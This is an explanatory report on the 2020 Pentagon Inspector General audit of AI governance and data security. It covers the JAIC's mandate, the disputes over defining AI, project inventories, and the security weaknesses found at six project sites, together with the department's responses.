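# The 2020 Inspector General audit of how the Pentagon governs and protects its AI (DODIG-2020-098)

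## The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the origins of the audit, 2018 to 2020

On June 29, 2020, the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Defense (DoD OIG) issued its *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (DODIG-2020-098). The department (DoD, which has also styled itself the Department of War since September 2025) then had hundreds of artificial intelligence (AI) projects under way. The audit found that DoD had no standard definition of AI in use and no department-wide governance framework for setting direction, establishing standards and prioritizing investments. It also found security weaknesses at all six sites the auditors inspected.

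The governance recommendations went to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), an office that DoD had created two years earlier to coordinate and speed up military AI. The security recommendations went to the four military services and two defense agencies. In June 2022, DoD folded the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023*.

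### What an audit recommendation can do

The DoD OIG is the department's internal watchdog. Its auditors interview officials, test systems and report what they find, but they do not run the programs they examine, and their recommendations are not orders. Officials may disagree with a recommendation, and may even leave a weakness in place if someone accepts the risk in writing. In 2020, for example, the auditors offered one defense agency the choice of carrying out a security recommendation or sending a signed document accepting the risk of not doing so.

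Officials cannot easily leave the audit's recommendations unanswered, because DoD Instruction 7650.03 requires them to resolve recommendations promptly. In the audit's cover memorandum, the DoD Inspector General asked officials to respond within 30 days to every recommendation still in dispute, and to provide proof within 90 days that they had completed the work on those they had accepted.

The OIG tracks its recommendations with three labels. A recommendation is "unresolved" while management has not agreed to carry it out or has not proposed anything that would address it, so it can be unresolved even if an official agrees with it in general terms. It becomes "resolved" when management agrees to carry it out or proposes another action that would address the underlying problem, even if nothing has changed yet. It stays open until the responsible office submits documents showing that it has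 done the work, and the OIG labels it "closed" only after verifying them.

On the day of the final report, 8 recommendations were unresolved, 23 were resolved and 3 were closed, counting each lettered part once for every office that received it. "Resolved" meant that DoD had agreed to act on a recommendation but had not yet finished doing so. Resolved and closed recommendations together made up about three quarters of the total.

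### The founding of the JAIC

Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of the JAIC in a memorandum of June 27, 2018. The center was to report to Dana Deasy, the department's Chief Information Officer (DoD CIO). Its overarching goal included delivering AI tools faster, synchronizing the department's efforts, and "scaling the Department-wide impact of AI," according to the memorandum as quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Defense Establishes Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2018).

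The center was to work mainly through National Mission Initiatives, large projects that applied AI to groups of urgent and closely related problems. Deasy had 30 days to consult the rest of the department and list the first initiatives, and the JAIC was to start on them within 90 days. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) noted that funds for the current year might well need Congress's approval, and that funds for 2019 would need a change to spending bills already moving through Congress. Military Times' *DoD Stands Up Its Artificial Intelligence Hub* (2018) reported that the JAIC was also due to take over Project Maven, a controversial program that used AI to identify objects in images and video.

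Deasy's list, along with a staffing and resourcing plan, was due on July 27, 2018, but the auditors found that most of this arrived on September 28. They asked the JAIC for its fiscal 2018 reporting and never received it, so they could not tell whether the center had submitted that part. In a further memorandum on September 11, the Deputy Secretary set a goal of a provisional JAIC by January 1, 2019 and a fully operational one by October 1, 2019. The auditors took "provisional" to mean staffed with people on loan and "fully operational" to mean staffed with permanent employees. By those definitions, the JAIC missed both dates.

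### Three sets of instructions

The center's duties grew while it was still becoming established. The DoD Inspector General traced them to an act of Congress, a department strategy and directions from the Deputy Secretary.

| Origin of the duty | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 (August 2018) | Define AI for use within DoD; write a strategic plan; speed up development and fielding; write classification guidance for all DoD AI activities; develop ethical and legal policies; govern and oversee AI policy |
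| DoD AI Strategy (public summary February 2019) | Deliver AI for key missions; build a central repository of AI tools; cultivate a workforce; work with companies, universities and allies; lead in military ethics and AI safety |
| Deputy Secretary of Defense | Carry out National Mission Initiatives; set up a department-wide cloud environment with shared data and tools; collaborate inside and outside government; develop a governance framework and standards |

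Section 238 matters most for what followed because it had the force of law and set a deadline. The President signed the act on August 13, 2018. The text printed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Research and development projects* (2018) gave the Secretary of Defense one year to designate a senior official with "principal responsibility" for coordinating the development and demonstration of AI and machine learning. Some of the official's duties were limited, such as giving technical advice to the services. Others carried more authority, such as ensuring that the AI programs of every military department and defense agency fitted the priorities set under the section. In laying out these duties, Congress did not say that the official had to come from the JAIC.

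The Secretary also had until August 13, 2019 to produce a definition of AI. For the purposes of the section, Congress supplied a five-part working definition, which *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) reproduced. The definition is broad. It covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight or that learn from data, systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, systems designed to think or act like a human, techniques for approximating a cognitive task, and systems designed to act rationally. In November 2020, more than a year after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service reported that there was still no official government definition.

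According to the audit, DoD delivered the strategy to Congress in June 2018, the same month as the founding memorandum, and published a summary on February 12, 2019. In the summary, the department identified the JAIC as the focal point for carrying out the strategy.

### Duties without the authority

In 2019, DoD's services, agencies and offices, which it calls Components, were developing and coordinating their own AI projects. At a hearing on March 12, 2019, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2019), Senator Joni Ernst described the challenge of "coordinating hundreds of disparate AI efforts across multiple offices and organizations." Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, was expected to do this and testified at the hearing. (Patrick Shanahan, who had founded the center, is a different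 person.) Jack Shanahan (2019) told the senators that he had been in the job for a little over two months and had previously run Project Maven.

The JAIC's founding memorandum gave the CIO one power over the Components, which had to coordinate with him on any AI project worth more than $15 million a year, ExecutiveGov reported. Congress had created the position of senior official for AI, but the Deputy Secretary did not designate the JAIC's director to fill it until October 2, 2019, 50 days after the legal deadline.

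The title came with a new deadline of March 30, 2020, which gave the director 180 days. Working with the technical director for AI in the department's research and engineering office, he had to deliver a formal DoD policy on AI, a division of roles and responsibilities, and a formal governance structure. The structure also had to implement both the strategy and Executive Order 13859, the President's February 2019 order on American leadership in AI.

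JAIC officials told the auditors that the late designation had delayed their work. They said that they had no authority to coordinate AI activities across DoD without it, and that the senior official was responsible for the governance requirements. They acknowledged that they were behind schedule and would miss the March deadline for a framework.

This is a good defense for the duties in section 238, because Congress gave them to an official whom DoD did not designate for more than a year. The audit blurred this point by stating that the act "required the JAIC" to produce a definition, a classification guide, and ethical and legal policies. But the defense does not cover everything. According to the DoD Inspector General, governance and standards were among the reasons for setting up the center in June 2018, and in May 2019, five months before the designation, Deasy was saying that the JAIC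 would develop a governance framework. Although the JAIC would have needed authority over the Army to enforce a framework on it, drafting one mostly takes staff and time.

The center also acted on at least one of the senior official's tasks before the post was filled. In section 238(e), Congress had required that official to complete a study on AI. In December 2018 the JAIC asked the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, for an independent assessment "in the spirit of" that requirement (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*). The RAND team consulted the congressional staff who had drafted the language and settled on three aims: to assess the state of AI relevant to DoD and correct misconceptions about it, to assess how well placed DoD was to use it, and to recommend improvements, including possible legislation.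 RAND published the study on December 17, 2019, while the audit was still in progress.

### What the JAIC did in the meantime

According to its officials, the JAIC spent its first two years mainly on hiring, on its first mission projects and on ethics.

The Deputy Secretary had identified at least 27 positions that the JAIC needed to fill, and the center filled them at first with people on loan from elsewhere in DoD for up to six months. The JAIC's deputy director told the auditors that constant turnover would make it hard to meet the center's mission requirements, so the center began recruiting permanent staff for the same positions. Deasy expected it to be fully staffed by June 30, 2020, nine months after the original target for full operation.

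DoD published the first mission projects in September 2018. One applied AI to humanitarian assistance and disaster relief, to save lives and limit damage. Another was predictive maintenance, which estimates the remaining useful life of a component or subsystem. JAIC officials defended putting such projects ahead of governance, saying the projects would improve military operations and help protect service members, citizens and allies.

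The work on ethics had begun outside the center. In July 2018 DoD's leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee, to draft principles for developing and using AI. The board reported in October 2019. As the DoD Inspector General summarized them, the principles call for people to exercise appropriate judgment over AI systems, for developers to take steps against unintended bias that could cause harm, and for safety and security testing throughout a system's life. The board also made 12 recommendations for putting the principles into practice, including a department-wide steering committee and a taxonomy of DoD's uses of AI based on ethical, safety and legal risks. DoD adopted the principles on February 24, 2020.

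The auditors credited the JAIC with this step toward governance, though someone else had largely drafted it. The step left the definition, the classification guide and the inventory of projects unchanged.

### Why the auditors changed their question

The DoD OIG began work in April 2019, six months before the JAIC's director became the senior official. It originally planned to determine whether DoD's AI portfolio had gaps and weaknesses in governance, protection, and ownership rights over AI data and technology. At the outset, the auditors found that DoD had not yet developed a department-wide framework or standards for AI, so they had nothing to assess the Components' projects against.

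The auditors therefore rewrote the objective. They would measure DoD's progress in developing an AI governance framework and check whether the Components had put security controls in place to protect their AI against internal and external cyber threats. The new objective left out ownership rights, and none of the recommendations deals with them.

The change meant that the auditors had to assess security and governance differently. For security, they could test systems against written rules, because the federal and DoD requirements for protecting information systems apply to AI projects as to any other information technology. They could check, for example, whether a system locks after 15 minutes of inactivity. For governance, they had a list of duties but no finished framework to inspect, so they worked out what one should contain from interviews with officials in the Components and from the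 RAND study. Officials who disliked a governance recommendation could therefore dispute the auditors' judgment about what DoD needed, as the DoD CIO did over the definition of AI.

The auditors finished in March 2020 and sent out a draft dated March 30, the day the JAIC's policy and governance structure were due. The services and agencies commented over the following weeks. On June 29, the OIG issued the final report, which recommended that the JAIC establish a governance framework, and it released a redacted version to the public on July 1. The date on which JAIC officials planned to issue the framework is redacted, but a timeline at the back of the report shows that Deasy expected the center to have fully implemented one by June 30, the day after the final report was issued.

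## What the audit found on governance, and how the department answered

By March 2020 the auditors had decided that a governance framework for military AI should contain six elements: a standard definition of AI, a security classification guide, a way to account for projects, a means of sharing data, legal and privacy standards, and a strategy for collaboration. RAND had also identified four of the six. The DoD Inspector General made these elements into the seven lettered parts of Recommendation A.1, splitting the accounting of projects into an inventory and a process for keeping it current, and addressed all seven to the director of the JAIC. The DoD CIO, Dana Deasy, answered on the director's behalf, agreeing with four parts and partly agreeing with three.

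| Part of A.1 | What the OIG wanted | The DoD CIO's answer | Verdict, June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Standard definition of AI, updated at least once a year | Partly agreed: keep the definition in the 2018 Strategy | Unresolved |
| b | Classification guide for data that AI projects use and produce | Partly agreed: cover only data the JAIC produces or modifies | Unresolved |
| c | Baseline inventory of current projects | Agreed: a 2019 baseline already exists | Resolved |
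| d | Process for identifying, tracking and reporting projects | Agreed: budget reporting and a biannual review | Resolved |
| e | Central repository for tools, data and policies | Agreed: the Joint Common Foundation | Resolved |
| f | Legal and privacy standards | Partly agreed: write procedures instead | Resolved |
| g | Strategy for finding similar projects and promoting collaboration | Agreed: more staff, new forums and the biannual review | Resolved |

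### Five definitions of AI

Because there was no standard definition of AI, the auditors asked each Component they visited how it defined the term, and printed five answers. Three came from the Army, Navy and Air Force. The others came from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which works to counter weapons of mass destruction, and the Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO), which adapts existing technology to new military uses.

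| Component | Its definition, in substance | Compared with section 238 |
|---|---|---|
| Army | An automated system that learns by itself and does several tasks through machine learning | Narrower: Congress also included systems that do not learn |
| Navy | The theory and development of computers for tasks that normally need human intelligence, such as vision or translation | Close to the statute's clause on human-like perception and cognition, but describes a field of work |
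| Air Force | The ability of machines to do tasks that normally need human intelligence, in software or in autonomous physical systems | Close to the same clause |
| DTRA (not formally approved) | The science or goal of building systems that solve problems without explicit programming and adapt to new situations | Close to the clause on learning |
| SCO | The rapid use of broad information to inform analytic decisions | No counterpart: mentions neither machines nor learning |

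Under section 238, a system counts as AI if it meets any one of five descriptions. A program that plans supply routes from rules engineers wrote by hand arguably qualifies, because Congress included systems that solve tasks requiring human-like planning. It would probably qualify under the Navy and Air Force definitions too, but it falls outside the Army's because it does not learn, and outside DTRA's because people programmed it explicitly. SCO's definition is broad enough to include a human analyst who reads many reports quickly.

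The statutory wording is not easy to apply either. In Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Mark Dalton of the think tank R Street pointed out that Congress set no threshold for "significant human oversight." Dalton also thought that the clause on techniques for approximating a cognitive task could cover basic statistical models, but saw an advantage in the breadth because new techniques will probably fit at least one of the five descriptions.

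### How one missile project changes a count

Officials disagreed about what counted as AI, even within a single organization. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager told the auditors that a missile project was an AI project because it used autonomous technology and algorithms. The project's manager said it was an autonomy project, not an AI project, because it used predefined flight formations.

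Suppose DoD asks the laboratory for a list of its AI projects and their funding. If the technical manager fills in the form, DoD counts the missile as an AI project and includes its budget in reported AI spending. If the project manager fills it in, DoD leaves the missile out of both totals.

The auditors found a similar disagreement over an unmanned vehicle at the Office of Naval Research. A contractor called it an AI project, while the office's AI portfolio lead called it an autonomy project that used AI to identify images from sensors. DoD's count of AI projects could include the missile, the vehicle, both or neither, depending on who answered.

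A standard definition might settle the argument over the missile. It would help less with the vehicle, because the portfolio lead already accepted that the vehicle used AI. Officials would still need rules for how much AI a project must contain to be listed, and for whether to report the cost of the whole vehicle or only of the image software. In the RAND study, Tarraf and colleagues noted that DoD's budgets leave out AI that is only a minor part of a larger system, which makes total AI spending hard to track.

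### Would a single definition help?

Tarraf and colleagues considered three ways of defining AI and found fault with each. A definition based on aspirations, such as machines that do what normally takes human intelligence, is easy to write but doesn't help sort investments, and it encourages hype. A definition based on techniques goes out of date because what people regard as AI changes. A definition based on capabilities, such as recognizing objects in images, is difficult because it requires predicting how fast technology will advance and what people will use it for.

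They concluded that DoD needed "some basic level of agreement" on what counted as AI when it tallied investments and assessed its need for skilled staff. But they doubted that a department-wide definition, however carefully written, would produce that agreement. Their interviewees were more hopeful. Of the 21 asked whether DoD would benefit from a single definition, 11 said yes, 6 said no and 4 had mixed feelings. Supporters thought it would help DoD track investments and manage senior leaders' expectations. Several interviewees warned that the services would interpret any standard wording in their own ways.

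The DoD CIO resisted the recommendation. He told the auditors that a common definition was important for accounting, but that DoD effectively had one already. In January 2019 the JAIC had recommended using the definition in the 2018 AI Strategy, and the department's AI Executive Steering Group had agreed. He said that changing it would be counterproductive and that the steering group was best placed to decide whether and when to update it. He added that, according to the RAND study, enforcing a department-wide definition "would likely be neither feasible nor helpful."

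This overstates what RAND found. In a footnote, Tarraf and colleagues had written only that it was "not clear" that enforcing a definition was feasible or helpful, and had called the tracking of AI programs an important open question. More seriously, the CIO cited RAND's doubts about definitions to defend the one in DoD's 2018 Strategy, which describes AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. RAND had given almost identical wording as an example of a definition with no practical use for sorting investments.

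The OIG noticed part of the contradiction, replying that the CIO seemed to support both the Strategy's definition and RAND's view that a department-wide definition would not help. It added that neither he nor the JAIC had told the Components about the decision. The Air Force's definition matched the Strategy's wording, but the other four did not. The OIG wanted the JAIC to work with the Components on a definition detailed enough for them to oversee, track and manage their projects, and it left the recommendation unresolved. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still citing the Strategy's definition in 2022.

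Two Components volunteered comments. The Deputy Chief of Naval Operations for Information Warfare feared that a single definition would be too broad, and suggested dividing it into types or tiers by application. A DTRA director also wanted tiers, because under a single definition a contractor doing a small piece of AI research might have to meet every security standard that applied to a large program.

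The OIG agreed that a single definition could be too broad but rejected DTRA's argument about security. Under federal security standards, organizations are already supposed to fit their controls to the mission and the risk, so calling a small project "AI" would not by itself subject it to the full set of controls.

The OIG was right that DoD needed a rule, since the department cannot govern projects it cannot identify, but RAND had the better argument about what kind of rule would work. The Air Force had put the Strategy's wording into its own 2019 AI annex, yet two managers at its laboratory still disagreed about a missile, although the auditors did not say whether either had read the annex. The Navy's tiers, with a stated threshold for each use, would have partly satisfied both sides.

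### Counting the projects

In April 2018 the Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office (CAPE), which analyzes programs and their costs for the Secretary of Defense, asked Components for a list of their AI projects. The DoD Inspector General received the resulting list of 456 projects in March 2019. Some of the projects had already ended, and the auditors judged the list too unreliable to show how many AI projects DoD had. In April 2019 they asked 23 Components to check project names, descriptions, funding and contacts. The responses identified 446 projects across 18 Components.

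The totals differ by only ten, but that is weak evidence that either list was accurate. New projects could have replaced ones that had ended, and both lists depended on what each Component chose to call AI.

The auditors then found errors in the newer list as well. To choose six projects for security testing, they sorted the 446 projects into six categories, put each category in random order and called the manager of the first project in each. Some projects did not meet the definition in section 238, and others contained no DoD data, so the auditors moved down the list until they found a suitable one. They did not report how many they rejected, so the error rate for the whole list cannot be estimated.

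The OIG asked for a baseline inventory (part c) and a process for keeping it accurate, with the Components validating the results (part d). The DoD CIO agreed to both. For the baseline, he cited a 2019 data call that the JAIC had coordinated with CAPE, and said that RAND had verified the results and the audit had refined them. RAND's public report gives only limited support for this. Tarraf and colleagues reviewed DoD's AI investments in an unreleased annex, but they reported that the department had no consensus on which investments counted as AI.

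As for the process, the CIO had issued guidance in August 2019 requiring Components to report AI investments in an annual budget exhibit on information technology and cyberspace activities. He also promised a biannual review of all AI projects, starting in mid-2020. RAND had recommended something similar. The OIG accepted both answers, but before closing the recommendations it wanted a copy of the refined inventory, an explanation of how the JAIC had checked it, and the results of the first review.

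### A classification guide for whose data?

A security classification guide lists which information about a system or program is classified, and at what level. AI projects can draw on many kinds of sensitive information. A predictive maintenance system, for example, may use sensor readings that reveal how often a piece of equipment fails. An Army engineer told the auditors that the lack of a guide was the biggest governance problem on his project. He found it hard to tell when publicly available information his team used to develop AI became DoD data that needed protection.

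The DoD CIO said that the JAIC was already writing a guide, using lessons from Project Maven's 2017 guide. The Secretary of Defense had given the JAIC's director authority to classify information up to top secret. But when the JAIC used another organization's data, it would follow that organization's rules unless it explicitly modified the data. The CIO therefore asked the OIG to delete "used and" from its recommendation, so that the guide would protect only data produced for AI projects.

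This was partly reasonable, because the office that originates sensitive information usually knows best why it is sensitive. But the guide the CIO described would have applied to the JAIC's own work and left out most of the other projects on the auditors' list, including the Army engineer's. Congress had asked for guidance on all of DoD's AI-related activities, and the Deputy Secretary had made the JAIC's director the official responsible. The OIG rejected the narrower guide because it wanted one that other Components could use as a baseline for writing their own.

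The director of the Army's AI Task Force warned that a single policy would not suit everything from releasable university research to highly classified systems. He also pointed out that AI models have weaknesses that ordinary software does not. An attacker may be able to reverse engineer a model to find its vulnerabilities and recover aspects of the data behind it. The OIG replied that the classification guide should address his concerns. That did not fully answer him, because a guide can tell staff how to mark and handle a model but does not make the model harder to attack.

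### The shared repository

According to the audit, the JAIC had taken no steps by March 2020 toward the central repository that the Strategy called for, and gave no timeline for it. This finding looks too harsh, because Tarraf and colleagues had reported in December 2019 that the JAIC was already working on a Joint Common Foundation that would include data pipelines and reusable tools.

The DoD CIO presented the foundation as his answer to part e. It was to be a collaborative environment at several classification levels, where developers could share source code, models and algorithms and access high-performance computers, test ranges and cloud services. The OIG accepted this but said it would close the recommendation only after the JAIC established the repository and sent the Components a process for keeping it current.

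RAND's interviewees were enthusiastic about the foundation, and some had wish lists for it. They also described problems that a shared platform would not solve. Some data owners resisted sharing because they feared a security breach in another organization, or because holding the data gave them influence. Other data lacked the documentation people needed to understand them. Tarraf and colleagues gave the example of an Army database that lists the number of tanks at a facility, but not whether that number covers working tanks, tanks assigned to a unit or every tank on the site. Standard data categories might have helped with this. The Navy suggested that the JAIC publish them with the repository, and the OIG agreed that they would be useful.

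### Procedures instead of legal standards

For part f, the DoD Inspector General gave the example of an AI-controlled vehicle that fails to identify an object and makes a deadly decision. DoD would then have to determine who was legally responsible. The auditors also found that some privacy protection depended on local practice. For example, a Marine Corps analyst had set up a process to remove names and birthdays from data before it entered a contractor-run research environment.

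The DoD CIO objected that no single standard could cover legal and privacy questions, because every case is different. He instead proposed standard operating procedures, which the JAIC would develop with the department's lawyers. The OIG accepted the procedures because they would still give Components and contractors guidance on assessing the legal implications of using AI. A procedure can require a legal review before anyone uses a system and still leave the outcome open. The CIO's change to the classification guide, by contrast, would have left most Components without the guidance that Congress had asked for.

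The OIG compromised by accepting less detail than it had wanted. The auditors had wanted privacy standards to explain how projects should collect personal information and obtain consent, but the CIO promised neither explanation in the reply. The JAIC only had to provide a signed copy of the procedures to close the recommendation.

### Collaboration without control

The auditors' main example of missed collaboration was suicide prevention. The Marine Corps was developing a system to identify marines at risk, while the Army was using data analytics for a similar purpose. The auditors suggested that the two could build one tool for all the services. In its comments on the draft, the Marine Corps asked the auditors to add that this should happen only if it was technically feasible and a better use of money. The final report does not include this condition. The Marine Corps also said the services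 did work together where they could, but could not see all of one another's projects.

The DoD CIO agreed to part g. He expected additional JAIC staff in fiscal 2021 to give the center a better view of projects across DoD and help eliminate duplicates. He again cited the biannual review, so three of his seven answers depended partly on a review that had not yet taken place.

The auditors wrote that an effective framework should let DoD enforce decisions about the use and purchase of technology, but nothing in Recommendation A.1 would have given the JAIC that power, which it would need to stop duplicate projects. The OIG addressed its recommendations to the JAIC's director, who could not grant himself authority over the services. Tarraf and colleagues had made this problem central to their study, finding that the JAIC could catalogue projects but could not direct investments or halt programs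 that did not fit the Strategy. They proposed either giving the JAIC authority over the services' AI budgets and workforce, which would probably need Congress's support, or setting up a council of service representatives under the JAIC's director, alongside a stronger central AI office in each service.

### The complaint about recent work

The DoD CIO supported the aims of the recommendations but complained that the report did not fully reflect the JAIC's work over the past year. The JAIC had given the Deputy Secretary an AI Implementation Plan, under which DoD would charter the steering group, a working group and nine subcommittees on subjects such as testing, acquisition and responsible AI. The OIG replied that it had acknowledged the JAIC's progress, including the adoption of ethical principles, but that more was necessary. FedScoop's *The DOD needs to define AI and protect its data better*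 (2020) reported the complaint but added that much of the audit echoed RAND's earlier criticism.

The complaint has some merit about the Joint Common Foundation. It is weaker elsewhere, because the committees were meant to produce a definition, a classification guide and an inventory, and the OIG was asking for the finished products.

When the public version came out in July, JAIC spokesperson Lieutenant Commander Arlo Abrahamson told C4ISRNET, a defense technology news site, that the center had "already begun implementing a framework that addresses the report's findings." He called the steering committee, working group and subcommittees a key pillar of it, but his statement gave no date for completing it. The JAIC's director had until July 29 to tell the OIG what he would do about the definition and the classification guide.

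## What the audit found on security, and how the services and agencies answered

The DoD Inspector General based the audit's security recommendations on visits to six of the 446 AI projects on its list, one from each category: the Army, the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Air Force, the defense agencies, and research and academia. Four were at service sites: an Army intelligence and information warfare directorate, a Marine Corps analytics office, a Naval Information Warfare Center and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Contractors ran the other two, one for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) and one for the Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO).

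At each site, the auditors interviewed project managers, system administrators and security officers. They tested how people logged in, how the site dealt with vulnerabilities, how it protected data and who could get into the building. They assessed the service sites against SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal systems from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They assessed the contractors against NIST's SP 800-171, which covers outside systems that hold sensitive government information.

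DoD's technical guides add exact limits for its systems, such as passwords of at least 15 characters and automatic locking after 15 minutes, but contractors could choose their own limits. The OIG had tried to change this in its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The DoD CIO's deputy replied that federal rules prohibited DoD from imposing its limits on contractors, and the OIG disagreed.

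### What six projects can show

The auditors found weaknesses at all six sites, but they called their sample "nonstatistical," meaning it cannot support an estimate for the whole department. Even a purely random sample of six projects would have left a lot of doubt, because if only 61% of DoD's AI projects had such weaknesses, all six would still have them about one time in twenty. The actual sample supports even less, because the auditors chose one project from each category regardless of the category's size and skipped projects they considered unsuitable.

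Major General John George, whose command ran the Army site, warned that its project might not be representative of the Army. The project had the equivalent of 5.5 full-time staff, plus 1.5 for system administration and security. The OIG did not claim a department-wide rate, but readers could easily infer one. Doubleday (2020) reported in *Pentagon watchdog finds military's AI data, technologies at risk of cyberattack* that DoD and its contractors had neglected important security controls.

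### What the auditors found at the sites

| Weakness | Service sites | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Missing multifactor authentication or strong passwords | Marine Corps, Air Force | DTRA's |
| Virus scans that skipped subfolders | None | SCO's |
| Missing scans for vulnerabilities | None | DTRA's |
| No regular monitoring of users | Army, Marine Corps | SCO's |
| Inadequate automatic locking | Air Force | DTRA's and SCO's |
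| Gaps in physical security | Army, Marine Corps, Navy | DTRA's and SCO's |

The auditors found 16 weaknesses in all, half of them at the two contractors and only one at the Navy site. The OIG redacted many of the details, including the physical security measure it wanted several sites to adopt. In the public version, the auditors reported no theft or break-in at the six sites.

At the Marine Corps site, staff needed a Common Access Card, the department's smart identity card, to enter the server room. The auditors found an unattended master key on a desk, and this key bypassed the card reader. The chief analyst said the keys belonged in a safe and that he had forgotten to lock them up. The server racks were not secure either.

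The site also did not require multifactor authentication, which combines at least two kinds of proof of identity, such as a password and a card. The chief analyst saw no threat to the network, because it had no internet connection and he trusted the people working on it. The auditors pointed out that authorized people can still steal or sabotage data. But when they compared the people who had used the network with the list of authorized users, they found no intruders.

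Some of the faults at SCO's contractor came from settings that nobody had checked. The system administrator had set the workstations to lock after 15 minutes but never confirmed that they did, and the auditors found they stayed unlocked for longer. The antivirus software was also skipping subfolders, and he was unsure whether it could scan them. The contractor fixed both problems, and SCO's director said the corrected scan found nothing abnormal.

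The DTRA contractor's problems may have been narrower than they appear in the table. The auditors wrote that the contractor did not scan its networks for vulnerabilities, and a network engineer said it had no timetable for installing scanning software on its workstations. DTRA replied that the contractor scanned its network every week but had initially left out some equipment. It also said the findings on passwords and locking concerned only a few systems used for machine learning computations, though those may well have been the systems that mattered most to the project.

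### Two causes

The OIG blamed the weaknesses at the service sites on a failure to keep checking that security controls worked and to assess the effect of missing ones. This explains only part of the problem. A routine inspection would probably have caught the unsecured server racks at the Marine Corps site, but staff at the Air Force Research Laboratory had left out the controls on purpose. They said the project used publicly available data on a network outside DoD, and that they would move the project to a better protected DoD network if the data became sensitive. The auditors confirmed that the DoD network required multifactor authentication.

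The OIG blamed the contractors' weaknesses on DoD's contracting offices, which did not verify compliance with SP 800-171 before awarding contracts or during the work. In its 2019 audit, the OIG had already found similar weaknesses at nine contractors and the same lack of verification by the offices that hired them. It also reported that 126 contractors had disclosed 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, including intrusions and stolen laptops. The OIG's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) later combined the AI audit with four others, covering 29 contractors in all. In all five audits, contracting officials had no process for verifying that contractors met the requirements.

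DTRA said that contracting officers do not usually have the skills to judge the consequences of a data loss, and that program managers or technical representatives should make that judgment. It added that its cybersecurity staff did not have the resources to evaluate systems at every contractor's site. The OIG agreed that contracting officers usually lack those skills and noted that it had asked them to work with the offices that needed the contracted work.

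SCO had no contracting officer for its project. The Department of the Interior had awarded the contract on SCO's behalf, as a prototype agreement outside the usual federal acquisition rules. SCO had kept responsibility for security, so the OIG redirected its recommendations to SCO's security director.

### The recommendations and the answers

In Recommendation B.1, the OIG asked the chief information officers of the four services to plan how they would correct five kinds of weakness:

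- a: missing multifactor authentication or strong passwords
- b: a lack of regular monitoring for unusual activity
- c: systems that do not lock after 15 minutes
- d: the lack of a redacted measure for monitoring people and responding to security incidents
- e: unsecured data centers, server racks and keys

Every service received all five parts, although none of the four sites had all five weaknesses. In Recommendation B.2, the OIG asked DTRA and SCO to verify that their contractors had fixed their own problems.

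| Office | Parts | Answer | Verdict, June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | B.1.a to e | Agreed: existing regulation already requires the controls | 5 resolved |
| Marine Corps | B.1.a to e | Agreed: site has fixed its problems, and later inspections will check other systems | 3 resolved, 2 closed |
| Air Force | B.1.a to e | Agreed: memorandum by July 1, 2020 | 5 resolved |
| Navy | B.1.a to e | Disputed the finding and did not answer the recommendations | 5 unresolved |
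| DTRA | B.2.a, c, e, g | Agreed: contractor has fixed or is fixing the problems | 4 resolved |
| SCO | B.2.b, d, f | Agreed on virus scans and monitoring; rejected a physical security measure | 1 closed, 1 resolved, 1 unresolved |

The Army cited a cybersecurity regulation dated April 4, 2019, the month the audit began. The regulation was already in force and had not prevented the weaknesses at the Army site, so the OIG sensibly asked for evidence that the Army was enforcing it. The exception was the requirements for server racks and keys, where the OIG asked only for a copy of the policy.

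In response to all five parts, the Air Force promised a memorandum reminding the officials who authorize its systems to follow existing security guidance. The OIG said it would close the recommendations after receiving the memorandum and, for four of the five, confirming that it covered the relevant control. This was a weak test because the OIG had attributed the weaknesses to a lack of checking, and the Air Force could pass without showing that anyone had checked a system.

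The Marine Corps said that its site now required strong passwords, monitored its servers daily and kept the master key in a safe. The OIG still required evidence from the site itself, such as system settings and monitoring notes. It closed the part on automatic locking because the auditors had already seen the site's systems lock after 15 minutes.

The OIG also closed part d for the Marine Corps, saying its auditors had confirmed during their visit that the site complied. This seems to conflict with the finding, which lists the Marine Corps among the sites without adequate physical monitoring. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot tell whether both passages concern the same measure.

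DTRA reported that its contractor had fixed the automatic locking, added the missing equipment to its weekly scans and put locks on its server racks. The contractor was also replacing passwords with tokens, small devices that generate changing login codes. The OIG asked for documents proving each change.

### Two disputes over physical security

The Navy and SCO both argued that NIST's standards did not require the measure the OIG wanted.

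Under SP 800-53, an organization rates the harm that would follow if its information leaked, was altered or became unavailable. It then applies a matching baseline of controls and can add stronger "enhancements." The Navy had rated its site moderate for leaks and alteration and low for availability. The Deputy Chief of Naval Operations for Information Warfare said that the disputed measure was an enhancement outside the baseline for those ratings, and that neither DoD nor the Navy required it. He asked the OIG to record the site as compliant.

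The OIG replied that SP 800-53 required automated ways of detecting and responding to suspicious physical access. It also cited a DoD instruction that requires organizations to add controls to the baseline where local conditions and risk assessments make them necessary. But it cited no risk assessment showing that this site needed more, and it said the monitoring would be necessary once the site began to use DoD data. The Navy could therefore fairly argue that it was complying at the time, but it had no good reason to ignore the recommendations, even if four of the five concerned weaknesses that the auditors had not found at its site.

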